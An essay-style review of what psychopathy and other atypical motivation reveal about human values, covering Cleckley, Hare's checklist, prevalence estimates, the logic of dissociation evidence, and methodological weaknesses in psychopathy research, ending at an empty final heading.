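# Psychopathy and Other Atypical Motivation as Evidence About Human Values

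## What is atypical motivation, and why ask it about human values?

Atypical motivation is a lasting pattern of wanting, caring or avoiding that differs markedly from most people's. Some people feel little concern when others suffer. Some feel almost no fear, feel pain without minding it, or lose the impulse to start doing anything, and a few care so much about strangers that they will undergo surgery to help them. Many of these people can converse and plan normally. Philosophers, psychologists and, more recently, a few artificial intelligence researchers have therefore used them as evidence when asking what we can learn about a motive that others think central to being human if a person can live, plan and talk normally without it.

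The motive may matter less than people suppose, or the life may look normal only from a distance. The psychiatrist whose case histories started most of the modern discussion held the second view. He studied psychopathy, a personality profile of callousness, lack of remorse, manipulation, impulsivity and antisocial conduct. Researchers have studied and argued over psychopathy more than any other kind of atypical motivation.

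### Cleckley's portrait

Physicians described something close to psychopathy long before they agreed on the word. In 1786 Benjamin Rush, an American, wrote about a man named Servin, a prodigy in science and art who had no appreciation of laws or moral norms. In France, Philippe Pinel wrote of an insanity without delirium. In *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, Sackris follows the idea that a person could lose the moral part of the mind and keep the rest, from these early accounts to present-day research. In 1923 the German psychiatrist Kurt Schneider applied "psychopathy" to every personality disorder, as Crego (2014) notes in *Psychopathy and the DSM*. By 1941 the word had become a loose label for patients whom psychiatrists could do nothing with, according to The New Republic's *The Man Who Invented the "Psychopath"*.

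Hervey Cleckley, an American psychiatrist, gave the term "psychopathy" a narrower sense. In *The Mask of Sanity*, Cleckley (1941) described patients he had met in a large psychiatric hospital and drew sixteen criteria from their histories. Some of the criteria describe the mask of the title: charm, good intelligence, and an absence of delusions or nervousness. Others concern conduct, such as unreliability, a failure to learn from experience and the lack of any plan for life. The rest concern feeling, and include an absence of remorse, shallow emotion and an incapacity for love. Few of the patients were especially violent. Cleckley was struck by how little they gained from their behavior. They stole and forged for trivial sums at risks an ordinary thief would refuse, and they tended to wreck any undertaking, honest or crooked, in which they were doing well.

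Cleckley compared one patient's condition to colour blindness, and later writers have often repeated the comparison. The man took no interest in other people's tragedy or joy, in books or in life, and could not see that such things moved anyone else. Cleckley wrote that he "can repeat the words and say glibly that he understands", but has no way of finding out that he does not. Sackris quotes the passage at length and treats it as a description of moral blindness, but it is broader, because beauty, ugliness, horror and humour meant as little to the man as good and evil did.

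Cleckley thought that a lack of emotion limits a person's grasp of value much as colour blindness limits sight. A colour-blind driver judges distance perfectly well, and may pass for a person with full colour vision until someone asks him to sort red apples from green. Cleckley called the defect in psychopathy semantic aphasia, after the loss of language that can follow a brain injury. But failing to sort the apples despite trying shows that a man cannot see the difference, whereas stepping over someone in distress could mean either that he missed what others would see or that he saw it and did not care. Cleckley's case histories do not separate these two possibilities, and a good deal of later research amounts to an attempt to do so.

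### Hare's checklist

Cleckley's criteria had no scoring scheme. The Canadian psychologist Robert Hare supplied one in 1980 and later revised it as the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, or PCL-R, which most researchers now use. *Psychopathy and the DSM—IV Criteria for Antisocial Personality Disorder* (Hare, Hart and Harpur, 1991) describes how a trained rater interviews the person, reads the institutional files, and scores each of 20 items 0 if it does not apply, 1 if it applies to some extent and 2 if it clearly applies. The rater needs the files to check the person's answers, because habitual lying is one of the items. Totals range from 0 to 40, and the usual threshold for psychopathy is 30 among researchers in North America, though many in Europe use 25.

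Eighteen of the items fall into two factors, which are groups of items whose scores tend to rise and fall together. Each factor divides into two facets. The full list below slightly simplifies the wording in *Psychopathy* (Jurjako, Malatesti and McMillan, 2018).

| Factor | Facet | Items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interpersonal | glib charm; inflated self-worth; habitual lying; manipulation |
| 1 | Affective | no remorse; shallow emotion; callousness; refusal to accept responsibility |
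| 2 | Lifestyle | craving for stimulation; living off others; no realistic long-term goals; impulsivity; irresponsibility |
| 2 | Antisocial | poor control of behaviour; early behaviour problems; juvenile delinquency; revoked release from prison; many types of crime |
| Neither | – | promiscuity; many short marital relationships |

In the prison samples that Hare and colleagues report, the two factors correlate at about 0.56, so they share roughly a third of their variation. Two people with the same high total can therefore have quite different traits. Someone with full marks on every item outside the affective facet would score 32, above even the North American threshold, with zeros for remorselessness, shallow emotion and callousness. Such a person is possible, though probably rare, and would be useless as evidence about life without remorse.

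Hare also altered Cleckley's portrait. He developed the checklist with prisoners, and Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021) point out in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* that it gives crime more weight than Cleckley did. Cleckley thought a psychopath might never break the law, but three of Hare's items (juvenile delinquency, revoked release and many types of crime) can hardly apply to someone who hasn't. Many researchers also think the checklist lumps together a low-anxiety "primary" type and a high-anxiety "secondary" one. Still, nearly everything people have inferred from psychopathy in recent decades depends on it.

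### The difference from antisocial personality disorder

Psychopathy overlaps with antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis in the American Psychiatric Association's manual, the DSM. The overlap misleads people, because clinicians can diagnose the disorder largely from a record of behaviour. The 1987 criteria required an adult to have shown at least three kinds of misconduct before the age of 15 and at least four kinds of antisocial behaviour since, outside episodes of schizophrenia or mania. They did not require the clinician to judge what the person felt. Hare and colleagues criticised the category as too broad, because it included offenders with quite different motives and capacities for guilt, and too narrow, because it excluded people with a psychopathic personality who had not committed the listed acts. The manual has changed since, but an overview in Psychiatric Times still describes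 the current diagnosis as almost wholly behavioural and notes that a person can qualify for it without lacking empathy. An alternative model in the DSM's fifth edition does rely on traits, and lets clinicians mark a psychopathic variant by low anxiety, little social withdrawal and strong attention-seeking.

Hare gave an example of the confusion in Psychiatric Times' *Psychopathy and Antisocial Personality Disorder* (1996). A Secret Service agent had asked him about an FBI report that almost half of the people who killed law officers met the criteria for antisocial personality. Hare answered that this did not surprise him, because he assumed the phrase meant the DSM diagnosis, which is common among prisoners. According to a 2005 book by the psychologist James Blair and his colleagues, excerpted in Gwern Branwen's *Notes on Psychopathy*, up to 80% of American inmates meet the criteria for that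 diagnosis, while 15 to 25% meet Hare's criteria for psychopathy.

### How common psychopathy is

The share of prisoners classed as psychopaths depends on which prisoners are tested and what cutoff score researchers use. Sanz-García and colleagues report that 15.7% of male and 10.3% of female prisoners scored 30 or more in the samples behind the North American norms for the PCL-R. In an earlier Canadian sample of about 1,200 men, the figure was 25%. Among the Spanish inmates in *Comparison between the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised and the Comprehensive Assessment of Psychopathic Personality*, 13.73% scored at least 30 and 39.21% scored at least 25, so using the lower cutoff nearly triples the number classed as psychopaths. *Associations of brain structure with psychopathy*, a German study, included anyone who scored at least 20. High scorers can also be hard to find. Of the 35 men in *Social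 preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners*, one scored at least 30 and four more scored between 25 and 29.

The evidence is thinner outside prison. Sanz-García and colleagues pooled fifteen studies of 11,497 adults and estimated that 4.5% were psychopaths, but rates in individual samples ranged from 0 to 21%, so the average is not a reliable guide. The rate was 1.2% in studies that used the PCL-R or a shortened version of it, and 5.4% in those that used other instruments, mostly questionnaires. One of the PCL-R samples excluded men with antisocial personality disorder, which would tend to remove psychopaths too and so lower the 1.2% figure. Blair and his colleagues estimated that 0.75% of men are psychopaths. They took the DSM's estimate that 3% of people in the community have antisocial personality disorder and assumed that a quarter of them are psychopaths, as in prison,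 though nobody has shown that the prison ratio holds elsewhere.

Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*, applied several rival definitions to 682 personality questionnaires and settled on a prevalence of about 0.55%, or three to four people. Few and Bucholz (2015), in *Epidemiology, Comorbidity, and Behavioral Genetics of Antisocial Personality Disorder and Psychopathy*, give a figure of about 1%. One adult in a hundred is therefore a reasonable rough estimate, though Few and Bucholz add that researchers have studied psychopathy almost exclusively in criminals.

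### Other kinds of atypical motivation

Psychopathy combines many traits, which makes it hard to tell which of them explains the unusual motivation. Researchers therefore compare it with conditions that affect different capacities. Autistic people often find it hard to work out what others think or feel, but many care a great deal when someone is hurt. Injury to the ventromedial frontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, can badly impair a person's practical decisions while leaving intelligence and knowledge of social rules largely intact. A very few people have lost both amygdalae, small structures deep in the temporal lobes, and some of them show remarkably little fear of outside threats.

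Other atypical cases involve pain or drive. Some people are born unable to feel pain, and some people with brain injuries still feel pain but no longer find it unpleasant. Damage to certain deep brain structures can take away the drive to act, leaving a patient who answers questions sensibly and carries out requests but otherwise sits for hours doing nothing. Exceptional altruists, such as people who donate a kidney to a stranger, are at the opposite end from psychopathy.

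"Atypical" is a statistical term. The kidney donors' motivations differ from most people's about as sharply as a psychopath's do, but few would call the donors defective for it. Whether an atypical pattern is also a disorder depends on something besides rarity, such as the harm it does or the failure of some biological function.

### Caring, judging and being moved

"Human values" here covers at least three things: what people care about, which acts they judge right or wrong, and which considerations move them to act. In an ordinary case all three occur together, as when a woman cares about her brother, judges that she ought to visit him in hospital, and goes.

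Motivation, valuing and moral judgment can occur separately even without a brain injury. A man may sincerely believe that he ought to give more to famine relief and feel no motivation to do so. A smoker reaches for a cigarette that she neither values nor approves of. A football supporter cares intensely about his team without thinking it morally better than the others. Atypical motivation separates the three further. A patient who has lost his drive may sincerely say that he loves his children while doing nothing that shows it.

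The separation matters because the same bad act can have different sources. A man who defrauds his elderly neighbour may not see anything wrong in it, may judge it wrong and not care, or may judge it wrong and feel some concern for her but take the money because, in the moment, he attends to nothing else. In all three cases he would have the same criminal conviction and could earn the same points on several of Hare's items, but the cases are evidence for quite different claims about value. Cleckley's patient, who found no meaning in joy or tragedy, is described as lacking the capacity to care, which does not establish that he cannot judge right from wrong.

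### Who uses the evidence

Moral philosophers have mostly been interested in moral judgment. Sentimentalists hold that it rests fundamentally on emotion, and rationalists that it rests on reason. Jurjako and colleagues describe how both have cited psychopathy as support for their view. Some philosophers deny that psychopaths make real moral judgments. Jesse Prinz wrote in 2007 that they "seem to comprehend morality, but they really don't" (quoted in Sackris). If that is right, it matters for blame as well as for moral theory. In 2009 the defence in the death-penalty case of Brian Dugan, a diagnosed psychopath, called the neuroscientist Kent Kiehl as a witness to argue that an abnormal brain reduced Dugan's responsibility.

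Psychologists of decision-making start with motivation. They ask which feelings people need in order to choose well, including for themselves, and they test this with tasks that involve no moral question. In a card game that Joseph Newman and colleagues devised in 1987, all of the first ten cards win, then nine of the next ten, then eight, and so on until none do. A sensible player stops once losses outnumber wins, and the psychologist records how long each person continues. If fear of loss normally makes people stop, those who feel less of it should play longer.

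AI researchers later asked whether intelligence brings decent values with it. Branwen compiled *Notes on Psychopathy* for the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. He considered the possibility that psychopaths are healthy and reasonably effective people, fully human and often normally brought up, who are nonetheless destructive and amoral. He asked what this would imply about how fragile human values are, and about the chance that an artificial mind would simply turn out kind. Each part of that supposition is a factual claim about psychopaths, whom researchers have mostly met only in prison.

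## What would show that a component of human value is essential?

Even if Branwen's supposition were entirely true, and some healthy, well-brought-up people lived without concern for anyone else, we would still not know whether concern is essential to human values, because "essential" can mean at least four things. A component of value is any capacity or motive that contributes to what a person cares about and chooses. It could be essential because it is part of what valuing is, because people need it every time they make a certain kind of judgment, because they need it only while learning to make such judgments, or because it is typical of the species. Evidence against one of these claims may not be evidence against another.

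### Empathy and moral judgment

The claim that empathy is essential to moral judgment can mean very different things, depending on the sense of "essential". Empathy here means affective empathy (sharing another person's feeling), as opposed to cognitive empathy (working out what the other person feels or thinks).

| Meaning of "essential" | Claim about empathy | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
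| Part of what it is | A moral judgment without empathy is a contradiction, like a married bachelor | A coherent description, even an invented one, of someone who makes such a judgment |
| Needed in use | No human being can make a moral judgment unless empathy is working at the time | Someone who loses empathy and goes on making moral judgments |
| Needed in development | No human being can learn to make moral judgments without empathy | Someone who never had empathy and learned anyway |
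| Typical of the species | Human beings normally have empathy and draw on it when they judge | A survey of many people; no single case would do |

A teacher who grew up with ordinary empathy might lose it at forty through a brain injury. She might feel nothing when a pupil cries, but still judge that mocking him was cruel, give her reasons, and argue with colleagues who disagree. Her case would count against the claim that people need empathy each time they make a moral judgment, but not against the claim that they need it to learn how, since she had forty years of shared feeling from which to learn what cruelty is. It would also be compatible with empathy being a normal part of human psychology, because one person's injury does not change what people are normally like.

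The claim that moral judgment consists partly of empathy is stronger than the others. If it were true, nobody could make a moral judgment without empathy, so the teacher seems to refute it too. But its defenders can reply that she now only repeats verdicts she used to reach, much as Prinz said that psychopaths only seem to comprehend morality. Further tests of her empathy would not settle the dispute, because both sides agree that she has none and disagree only about what counts as a moral judgment. A novelist might also describe an angel that makes moral judgments by reason alone. If the story makes sense, empathy is not part of the concept of moral judgment, though human brains may still need it to make such judgments.

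People may need an ability to learn something but not to keep doing it afterwards, and this can mislead researchers. Some children have great trouble with grammar although their general intelligence seems normal. *Development itself is the key to understanding developmental disorders* (Karmiloff-Smith, 1998) discusses the hypothesis that, as infants, these children were slightly slow to process rapid changes in sound. The sound problem might clear up by adolescence while the grammar problem remained. A psychologist who met these children only as teenagers would find that they heard well, and might wrongly conclude that their trouble with grammar had nothing to do with processing sound. *Are developmental disorders like cases of adult brain damage?* (Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith, 2002) reports a similar pattern in computer simulations of language learning, where damaging an artificial network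 before training could have very different effects from damaging the same network after it had learned.

### Counterexamples and correlations

If a component of human value is essential to a capacity, nobody can have the capacity without it. One person who has the capacity but lacks the component is therefore enough to show that the component isn't essential. The component must really be missing, though, and what looks like the capacity must really be that capacity.

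Even then, someone who judges well without empathy would show only that this is possible, and most people might still judge with it. Fischer-Baum and Campana (2017), in *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology*, discuss people who can still read after a stroke has damaged the part of the left hemisphere that readers normally use. These patients may be relying on a second, less efficient pathway on the right that everybody has. If so, they prove that a person can read without the left-hemisphere area, even though nearly everyone else reads with it. *Rise and fall of modular orthodoxy* makes the general statistical point that a striking pattern in one patient proves that such a mind exists, but not that it is universal or even common.

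If a man lacks both F and G, the evidence that G depends on F is much weaker. A man with little empathy may make poor moral judgments because he lacks empathy, but something else may have damaged both. The philosopher Heidi Maibom has suggested that a person who is transfixed by a goal may lose sight of both other people's welfare and moral rules, in which case narrow attention would explain both failures. Two unrelated capacities may also depend on neighbouring parts of the brain, so that most injuries that destroy one destroy the other. According to Davies, in *Double Dissociation*, the psychologist Max Coltheart thought this possibility was of no interest to psychology. The dependence could also run the other way, if a man has stopped paying attention to other people's pain because he has never thought that it matters.

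To test whether one capacity affects another, we can change it alone and watch what happens to the other. Karmiloff-Smith reports that training children only in the processing of sound improved their grammar, which is better evidence of a causal link than any number of children who are bad at both. A similar experiment on empathy would need training that raises it, and Maibom notes that earlier attempts to train psychopaths did not improve them.

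### One capacity that looks like two

A dissociation is a case where one capacity is impaired and another is spared. Dissociations are the main evidence that two capacities are separate, but the simplest kind is easy to misread.

Damage to a single capacity can make a person fail one task and pass another, because the failed task demands more of that capacity. Suppose a person has one capacity for responding to other people's feelings, and an illness cuts it from 100 units to 60. Comforting a sobbing child takes 50 units, while noticing that a colleague is hiding her hurt takes 80. The person still comforts the child as well as anyone but misses the colleague's distress entirely. A psychologist who saw only these two results could easily conclude that the illness had destroyed a faculty for responding to hidden distress and spared a separate one for open distress. Tim Shallice, a British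 neuropsychologist, called such patterns resource artefacts. His example was a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Nobody would infer from this that the brain has a separate reading system for rare words.

Psychologists try to rule out this explanation by finding another person with the reverse pattern. If there were only one capacity, no one could notice the colleague's hurt but be unable to comfort the child, because anyone with the 80 units needed for the first would also have the 50 needed for the second. The two people together would form a double dissociation, a term the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced in 1955.

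Davies gives a well-known example from memory research. In the 1960s most psychologists thought that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. A patient known as HM fitted that view. After surgeons removed parts of his temporal lobes, his short-term memory still worked well enough for him to repeat six digits in order, but he could not retain new events. Then Elizabeth Warrington told Shallice about KF, a man with a head injury who could recall only the first of two digits but whose long-term learning was normal. Shallice told her that this was theoretically impossible, but the case shifted opinion towards models in which information can reach long-term memory by another route. Some writers on morality have tried to pair psychopathy with autism in the way that HM is paired with KF.

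Most test scores come in degrees, so the artefact can return in a subtler form. Suppose two tasks draw on a single capacity, but performance on one holds up until the damage is severe and then collapses, while performance on the other declines steadily. A patient with 60 units of the capacity left might score 90 on the robust task and 60 on the steady one. Another, with 20 units left, might score 5 and 20. This looks like a double dissociation because each patient does better on a different task, but the mildly damaged patient outscores the severely damaged one on both. Shallice therefore required comparing the patients on each task, with each patient outscoring the other on one. By that standard, psychopathic and autistic people would each have to outscore the other group on some task, and it would not be enough for the two groups to have different weakest tasks.

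### Damage as subtraction

Cognitive neuropsychologists study people with brain damage to learn how the normal mind works. Alfonso Caramazza set out the assumptions behind this work in the 1980s, and Coltheart and others developed them. As Davies describes them, the assumptions are that all normal people share the same basic mental architecture, that this architecture consists of somewhat independent parts, and that damage weakens or removes parts without adding new ones. Anyone who draws conclusions about human values in general from a psychopath relies on at least some of these assumptions.

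A conclusion about one patient applies to everyone else only if people share the same mental architecture. If people differ in how feeling and judgment are connected, a man who judges well without empathy may never have used empathy for judging. But assuming a shared architecture does not justify averaging over patients. Caramazza argued that a group's average score is meaningless unless everyone in the group has the same damage. This is a problem for research on psychopathy, which relies heavily on group averages, because people can reach the same checklist total through different traits.

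The assumption that the parts are separate also needs evidence beyond the dissociations. Shallice pointed out that two people with blind spots in different places form a perfect double dissociation. One might see normally at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, and the other at 15 but not at 9. This doesn't show that the visual system has a separate component for each angle, because the visual field is continuous and damage can cause a blind spot anywhere in it. Similarly, if concern for others varied continuously with, say, how close people feel to someone, one patient could lack concern only for family and another only for strangers without there being two kinds of concern.

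Critics have most often attacked the idea that brain damage only removes mental processes and never adds new ones, because brains plainly reorganise after injury. Fischer-Baum and Campana answer that the brain can change without changing the design of the mind. When a patient recovers some reading and the right hemisphere becomes more active, the usual function may have moved to a new place, or an old backup may have taken on more of the work, and neither would be a new kind of mental process. They add that nobody has yet shown that reorganised brains do have new kinds of process, and that the field's successes suggest that its assumptions are roughly right. This defence is fair, but it rests largely on an absence of evidence, and they admit that we can learn little from brain scans about which kind of change has occurred.

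### Minds that developed differently

All of that concerns adults who had ordinary minds before an injury. Psychopathy usually has a much longer history, and Hare's checklist includes early behaviour problems. Karmiloff-Smith objects to treating an unusual mind of this sort as a normal mind with a piece missing. The parts of an adult mind become specialised as a child grows, so an early difference in one part can alter how all the others form.

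Her main example is Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition. People with it have serious trouble with spatial tasks, numbers and planning, but they score as well as other people on standard tests of face recognition. Some psychologists therefore described them as having an intact faculty for recognising faces alongside damaged ones. Karmiloff-Smith and her colleagues found that people with Williams syndrome reached these normal scores by a different process, relying mainly on single features, whereas most people recognise a face mainly by the arrangement of the whole.

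Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith coined "Residual Normality" for the assumption that everything outside the obvious deficit has developed normally. They grant that it may be true of some people, but object that researchers who take it for granted stop investigating once a score falls in the normal range. Jackson and Coltheart had argued in 2001 that we can ask what is wrong with a mind now without asking how it came to be that way. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith accept that the questions are different, but deny that the answers are independent, because any adult mind we describe must be one that some course of development could produce. Critics replied in *How connectionist simulations fail to account for developmental disorders in children* (2003) that no developmental disorder had provided evidence of a fundamentally abnormal architecture and that the available evidence favoured Residual Normality.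 The face-recognition results show that a normal score can conceal an abnormal process, but not how often this happens.

The objection weakens some inferences about value more than others. Imagine a man, callous since childhood, who correctly sorts acts into right and wrong, perhaps by consulting a memorised list of what other people condemn. Whichever method he uses, he refutes the claim that nobody can learn to sort acts correctly without empathy. But he is poor evidence about how other people sort them, and if moral judgment requires more than correct sorting, he may not be making moral judgments.

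### What patterns of deficit can identify

In *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology* (1994), the philosopher of science Clark Glymour asked whether investigators who could examine as many patients as they liked could work out the architecture of the normal mind from what each patient can and cannot do. He represented a mind as a diagram in which arrows run from inputs, through hidden parts, to outputs. A capacity is the ability to produce a certain output from certain inputs. He assumed that all normal people have the same diagram, that damage only deletes parts or arrows, that a capacity fails if anything on its path is missing, and that every possible pattern of damage eventually turns up in some patient. By his definition, a method succeeds if it eventually settles permanently on the right diagram, even if the investigator never knows that it is right.

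His simplest example has two inputs and two outputs, which makes four capacities, one for each pairing of an input with an output. As an illustration, let the inputs be a face and a voice, and let the outputs be naming a person's feeling and comforting that person. One possible diagram sends everything through a single hub, which we might call empathy. Another gives each capacity its own path. Suppose a patient can name feelings from faces and comfort people on hearing their voices. If there is a single hub, then both inputs, both outputs and the hub must all be working, so she must have all four capacities. If she cannot name a feeling from a voice, the single-hub diagram is wrong. With separate paths, any combination of losses is possible.

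Glymour showed that an investigator can solve problems of this kind by choosing a candidate diagram that allows every pattern seen so far and as few others as possible. This procedure considers only which patterns occur and gives double dissociations no special weight. It can't distinguish between some diagrams, though, because a single part and a cluster of parts in the same position can allow exactly the same patterns. Cleckley's two possibilities, failing to see what matters to others and seeing it without caring, could be related in this way. If we observed only whether a man helped, a break at either stage would look the same.

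The favourable result depends on treating damage as all or nothing. Glymour next assumed that a damaged part could still support easy capacities while failing at demanding ones, as in the example of the 60 units. If naming feelings from voices demands the most from the hub, slight damage to the hub will remove only that capacity, which is the pattern that seemed to rule the hub out. Glymour concluded that working back from deficits to architecture is "hopeless" without independent knowledge of which capacities are the most demanding.

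Double dissociation has the same problem. Suppose that judging an act and feeling for its victim both use two parts of the mind, one that directs attention and one that produces emotion, each with 100 units of capacity. Judging needs 80 units of attention and 50 of emotion, while feeling for the victim needs 50 of attention and 80 of emotion. An injury that cuts attention to 60 stops a person judging but leaves the feeling intact, and one that cuts emotion to 60 does the reverse. The two patients would seem to prove that judgment and feeling are separate faculties, but the separate parts are attention and emotion, and judgment and feeling each use both. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* reports a similar result from systematically damaging a simple electrical system. It concludes that double dissociations in a system built from parts typically do not reveal what the parts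 are.

Davies does not dispute Glymour's mathematics but thinks Glymour's standard is too high, because no science has a method that guarantees the right theory. KF's case did not prove that there are two routes into memory, but it made that theory much more credible than its rival, which is all neuropsychologists need from a patient. Chater is more sceptical, but his view is compatible with this. He thinks double dissociation is unreliable as a general way to uncover the structure of the mind, so each piece of evidence has to be judged on its merits. Someone who infers separate faculties from psychopathy therefore needs to argue that the tasks psychopathic people passed were not simply easier than the ones they failed.

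### Reduced, not absent

The simple counterexample, a person who lacks F but has G, avoids Glymour's difficulty because it makes no claim about how the mind is organised, but it does require F to be absent. Maibom argues that psychopathy hardly ever meets this requirement. On her reading of the research, psychopaths can empathise, make decent decisions and feel fear, though they do some of these things less, or less well, than other people, and they differ a good deal among themselves. She thinks philosophers should speak of deficits rather than lacks, and she criticises both those who say that psychopaths have no empathy and those who say that they have no conception of a reason.

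Maibom also places psychopathy on a continuum with ordinary failures of feeling. People who adore their dogs eat meat from factory farms without distress, and people who were tender with their own families have treated slaves and foreigners with great cruelty. They can empathise, but they don't when it would get in the way of something they want. She suggests that the callousness of psychopaths may be a wider version of the same thing. The comparison counts against assuming that indifference proves incapacity, but it fits some cases better than others. Cleckley's patient gained nothing by being unmoved by books and by other people's joy, so self-interest does not obviously explain that indifference.

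If Maibom is right, most arguments that use psychopaths as counterexamples fail, even when their conclusions are true. Suppose that moral judgment needs 50 units of concern for others, and that a psychopath has 60 of the usual 100. He will judge as well as anyone else, and a philosopher who describes him as having no concern will wrongly conclude that judgment does not need it. His judgment would fail if he lost another 11 units. At most, his case shows that judgment does not need the 40 units he is missing, which would still refute the view that judgment declines in step with concern. But the tests of concern that psychologists use have no known zero point, so they cannot tell from a low score whether someone has 60 units left or 6.

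## How far can studies of psychopathy be trusted?

Even a test of concern with a true zero point would mislead psychologists if they gave it to the wrong people. Researchers usually recruit in prisons and mostly identify psychopaths with Hare's checklist, so a fault in either step affects whatever they measure next, whether moral judgment, empathy or brain activity. Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, a philosopher who works on forensic science, is a persistent critic of the field. His *False-Positives in Psychopathy Assessment* (2018) gives two possible reasons why so many of the field's findings conflict or fail to replicate. Either the checklist identifies people as psychopaths who are not, or the condition does not exist.

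### Findings built into the diagnosis

Lack of remorse and lack of empathy are both items on the checklist. If a psychologist picks prisoners with high scores, asks them about their victims, and reports that they show little remorse, she has mostly repeated what the raters wrote down. She would learn more by testing something the raters never saw, such as whether the prisoners' palms sweat when they watch someone in pain.

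The same circularity affects research on crime, where it is easier to miss. Early behaviour problems, juvenile delinquency, revoked release and many types of crime can together add eight points to a person's checklist score. If high scorers later commit more crimes than other people, that is partly because past crime predicts future crime. Psychologists call this criterion contamination. In The Brains Blog's *So, Is Psychopathy Simply a Big Juicy Nothingburger?*, Larsen cites a 2010 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) as evidence that the checklist's weak link with violence comes entirely from its items about behaviour. If so, the link is not evidence that callousness makes people violent.

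Raters also have to infer feelings from deeds, and they can get this wrong. Larsen discusses Walter Mattner, who took part in the mass shooting of Jews in Belarus. Mattner wrote to his fiancée that his hand had trembled at the first truckload of victims, but that by the tenth he was aiming steadily. He also mentioned his own two babies in the letter. He would score points on many of the checklist's items, yet the trembling suggests that he had ordinary emotions and that repetition had dulled them. Other killers may have persuaded themselves that their victims did not matter morally.

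Larsen calls such people false positives and wants researchers to exclude them. On his account, a man who sincerely loves his children is not a psychopath, however he behaves at work. This rule might help a researcher studying the childhood causes of a general lack of feeling, but it would ruin a study of whether psychopaths lack feeling, because it would remove everyone who could have shown that they don't.

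### One score, many kinds of people

Two men could each reach the usual threshold of 30 by scoring two on fifteen items and zero on the other five. If they had no zeros in common, they would differ as much as the scale allows on ten of the twenty items, perhaps including the trait under study. Even if raters gave only twos and zeros, there would be 15,504 ways to score exactly 30, though most are probably rare because scores on the items tend to be correlated.

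Mixing primary and secondary psychopaths makes this worse. The primary type, which Ben Karpman named in 1941, is calm and emotionally flat, while the secondary type is anxious and impulsive. The invented scores below show what can happen when a psychologist averages the two types together.

| Group | Fear before a shock | Anger at an insult |
|---|---|---|
| Other prisoners | 50 | 50 |
| Ten primary psychopaths | 20 | 20 |
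| Ten secondary psychopaths | 80 | 90 |
| Average of the twenty psychopaths | 50 | 55 |

The average psychopath in this study has normal fear and a slightly short temper, but none of the twenty men is like that. The psychologist would conclude that psychopathy has no effect on fear, although all twenty have abnormal fear. A second laboratory, with fifteen primary psychopaths and five secondary ones, would get an average of 35 and report a lack of fear. A third, with five primary and fifteen secondary, would get 65 and report too much fear. All three laboratories could do their work perfectly and still contradict one another. Offenders of both types tend to score high on both factors of the checklist, so selecting people with high scores on Factor 1, the interpersonal and emotional half, would not solve the problem. Researchers have to measure anxiety separately to tell the two types apart.

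### Prisoners as subjects

Studies of psychopathy in prisons miss callous people whom the police haven't caught. Suppose callousness and carelessness are unrelated, and that among a hundred callous men, half are careless and half plan carefully. If the police catch 60% of the careless men and 10% of the careful ones, thirty careless men and five careful men go to prison. A psychologist who studies only these prisoners will find that 86% of callous men are careless, although only half of the original hundred were. Prison studies can therefore exaggerate how often people without concern for others also manage their own lives badly.

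Prisoners' lives before and during prison can also affect their brains. In The Marshall Project's *Have We Been Wrong About ‘Psychopaths’?*, Larsen lists head injuries, drug use and solitary confinement as possible explanations for the few patterns that brain scans have shown. Comparing psychopathic prisoners with other prisoners helps only if the two groups have similar histories in these respects, and he says most studies do not check this properly.

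Researchers could study people outside prison, but if about one adult in a hundred is a psychopath, they would have to screen around 3,000 people to find thirty. In practice, studies outside prison mostly compare rather callous people with less callous ones. Gillespie, Jones and Garofalo, in *Psychopathy and dangerousness*, are somewhat reassured that psychopathic traits tend to correlate with the same things inside and outside prison. That makes it less likely that the findings are products of imprisonment, but it doesn't show what the most psychopathic people outside prison are like.

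### Lying and self-report

Habitual lying is one of the items on Hare's checklist, so psychologists who give psychopaths a questionnaire are asking people chosen partly for dishonesty to describe themselves honestly. A prisoner who hopes for parole also has an obvious reason to seem kind. When researchers told people to make a good impression on such questionnaires, those with psychopathic traits were especially good at it. The same worry applies to any test with a socially approved answer, including many tests of moral judgment. A psychopath who gives the approved answer may believe it, or may just know what the psychologist wants to hear.

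Clinicians can check what people say against their files, but clinicians' ratings do not agree well with questionnaires. Total scores from the two methods correlate at about 0.29 to 0.44. For Factor 1 traits, some studies have found that the two methods share less than 3% of their variation. A student who describes himself as callous and a prisoner whom a clinician rates as callous may therefore have little in common.

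One meta-analysis tested whether the method of measuring psychopathy changes the results on emotional tasks. The researchers found 80 suitable papers that used clinicians' ratings, but only two also reported questionnaire scores. After writing to the other authors, they had eight studies to pool. Emotional responsiveness correlated with clinicians' ratings at -0.03 and with questionnaire scores at 0.03. Neither correlation differed reliably from zero or from the other.

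The researchers suggest that findings from the two methods may be comparable, but the near-zero correlations are weak evidence for this. Shoe size and month of birth would presumably also both correlate at about zero with emotional responsiveness, though they measure different things. The eight studies also used very different tasks, from naming the emotion in a face to gambling, so opposite effects may have cancelled out. The results are still evidence against a strong link between psychopathy and poor performance across such tasks.

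How psychopathy is measured does seem to affect its correlation with dangerous behaviour. Gillespie and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.335 when people rated themselves and 0.210 when clinicians rated them. One possible reason is that some people filled in questionnaires about both their personality and their aggression, and someone who likes to present himself as tough would score high on both.

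### A matter of degree

Gillespie and colleagues also cite evidence that psychopathy is a continuum, with no natural gap between psychopaths and everyone else. If they are right, the threshold of 30 is like the height at which we start calling people tall. A man who scores 30 is more like a man who scores 29 than like one who scores 38, but a study that compares "psychopaths" with "non-psychopaths" groups him with the man who scores 38.

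Psychopathy scores can form a continuum even if a small number of people's lack of concern has an unusual cause. Human height is also continuous, even though a few very short people have a growth disorder and most do not.

There is also a limit to what psychologists can learn from mildly callous student volunteers. If moral judgment needs only a certain minimum of concern, volunteers who are all above that minimum will judge equally well, and studying more of them would not show what happens below it.

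### Small samples and missing results

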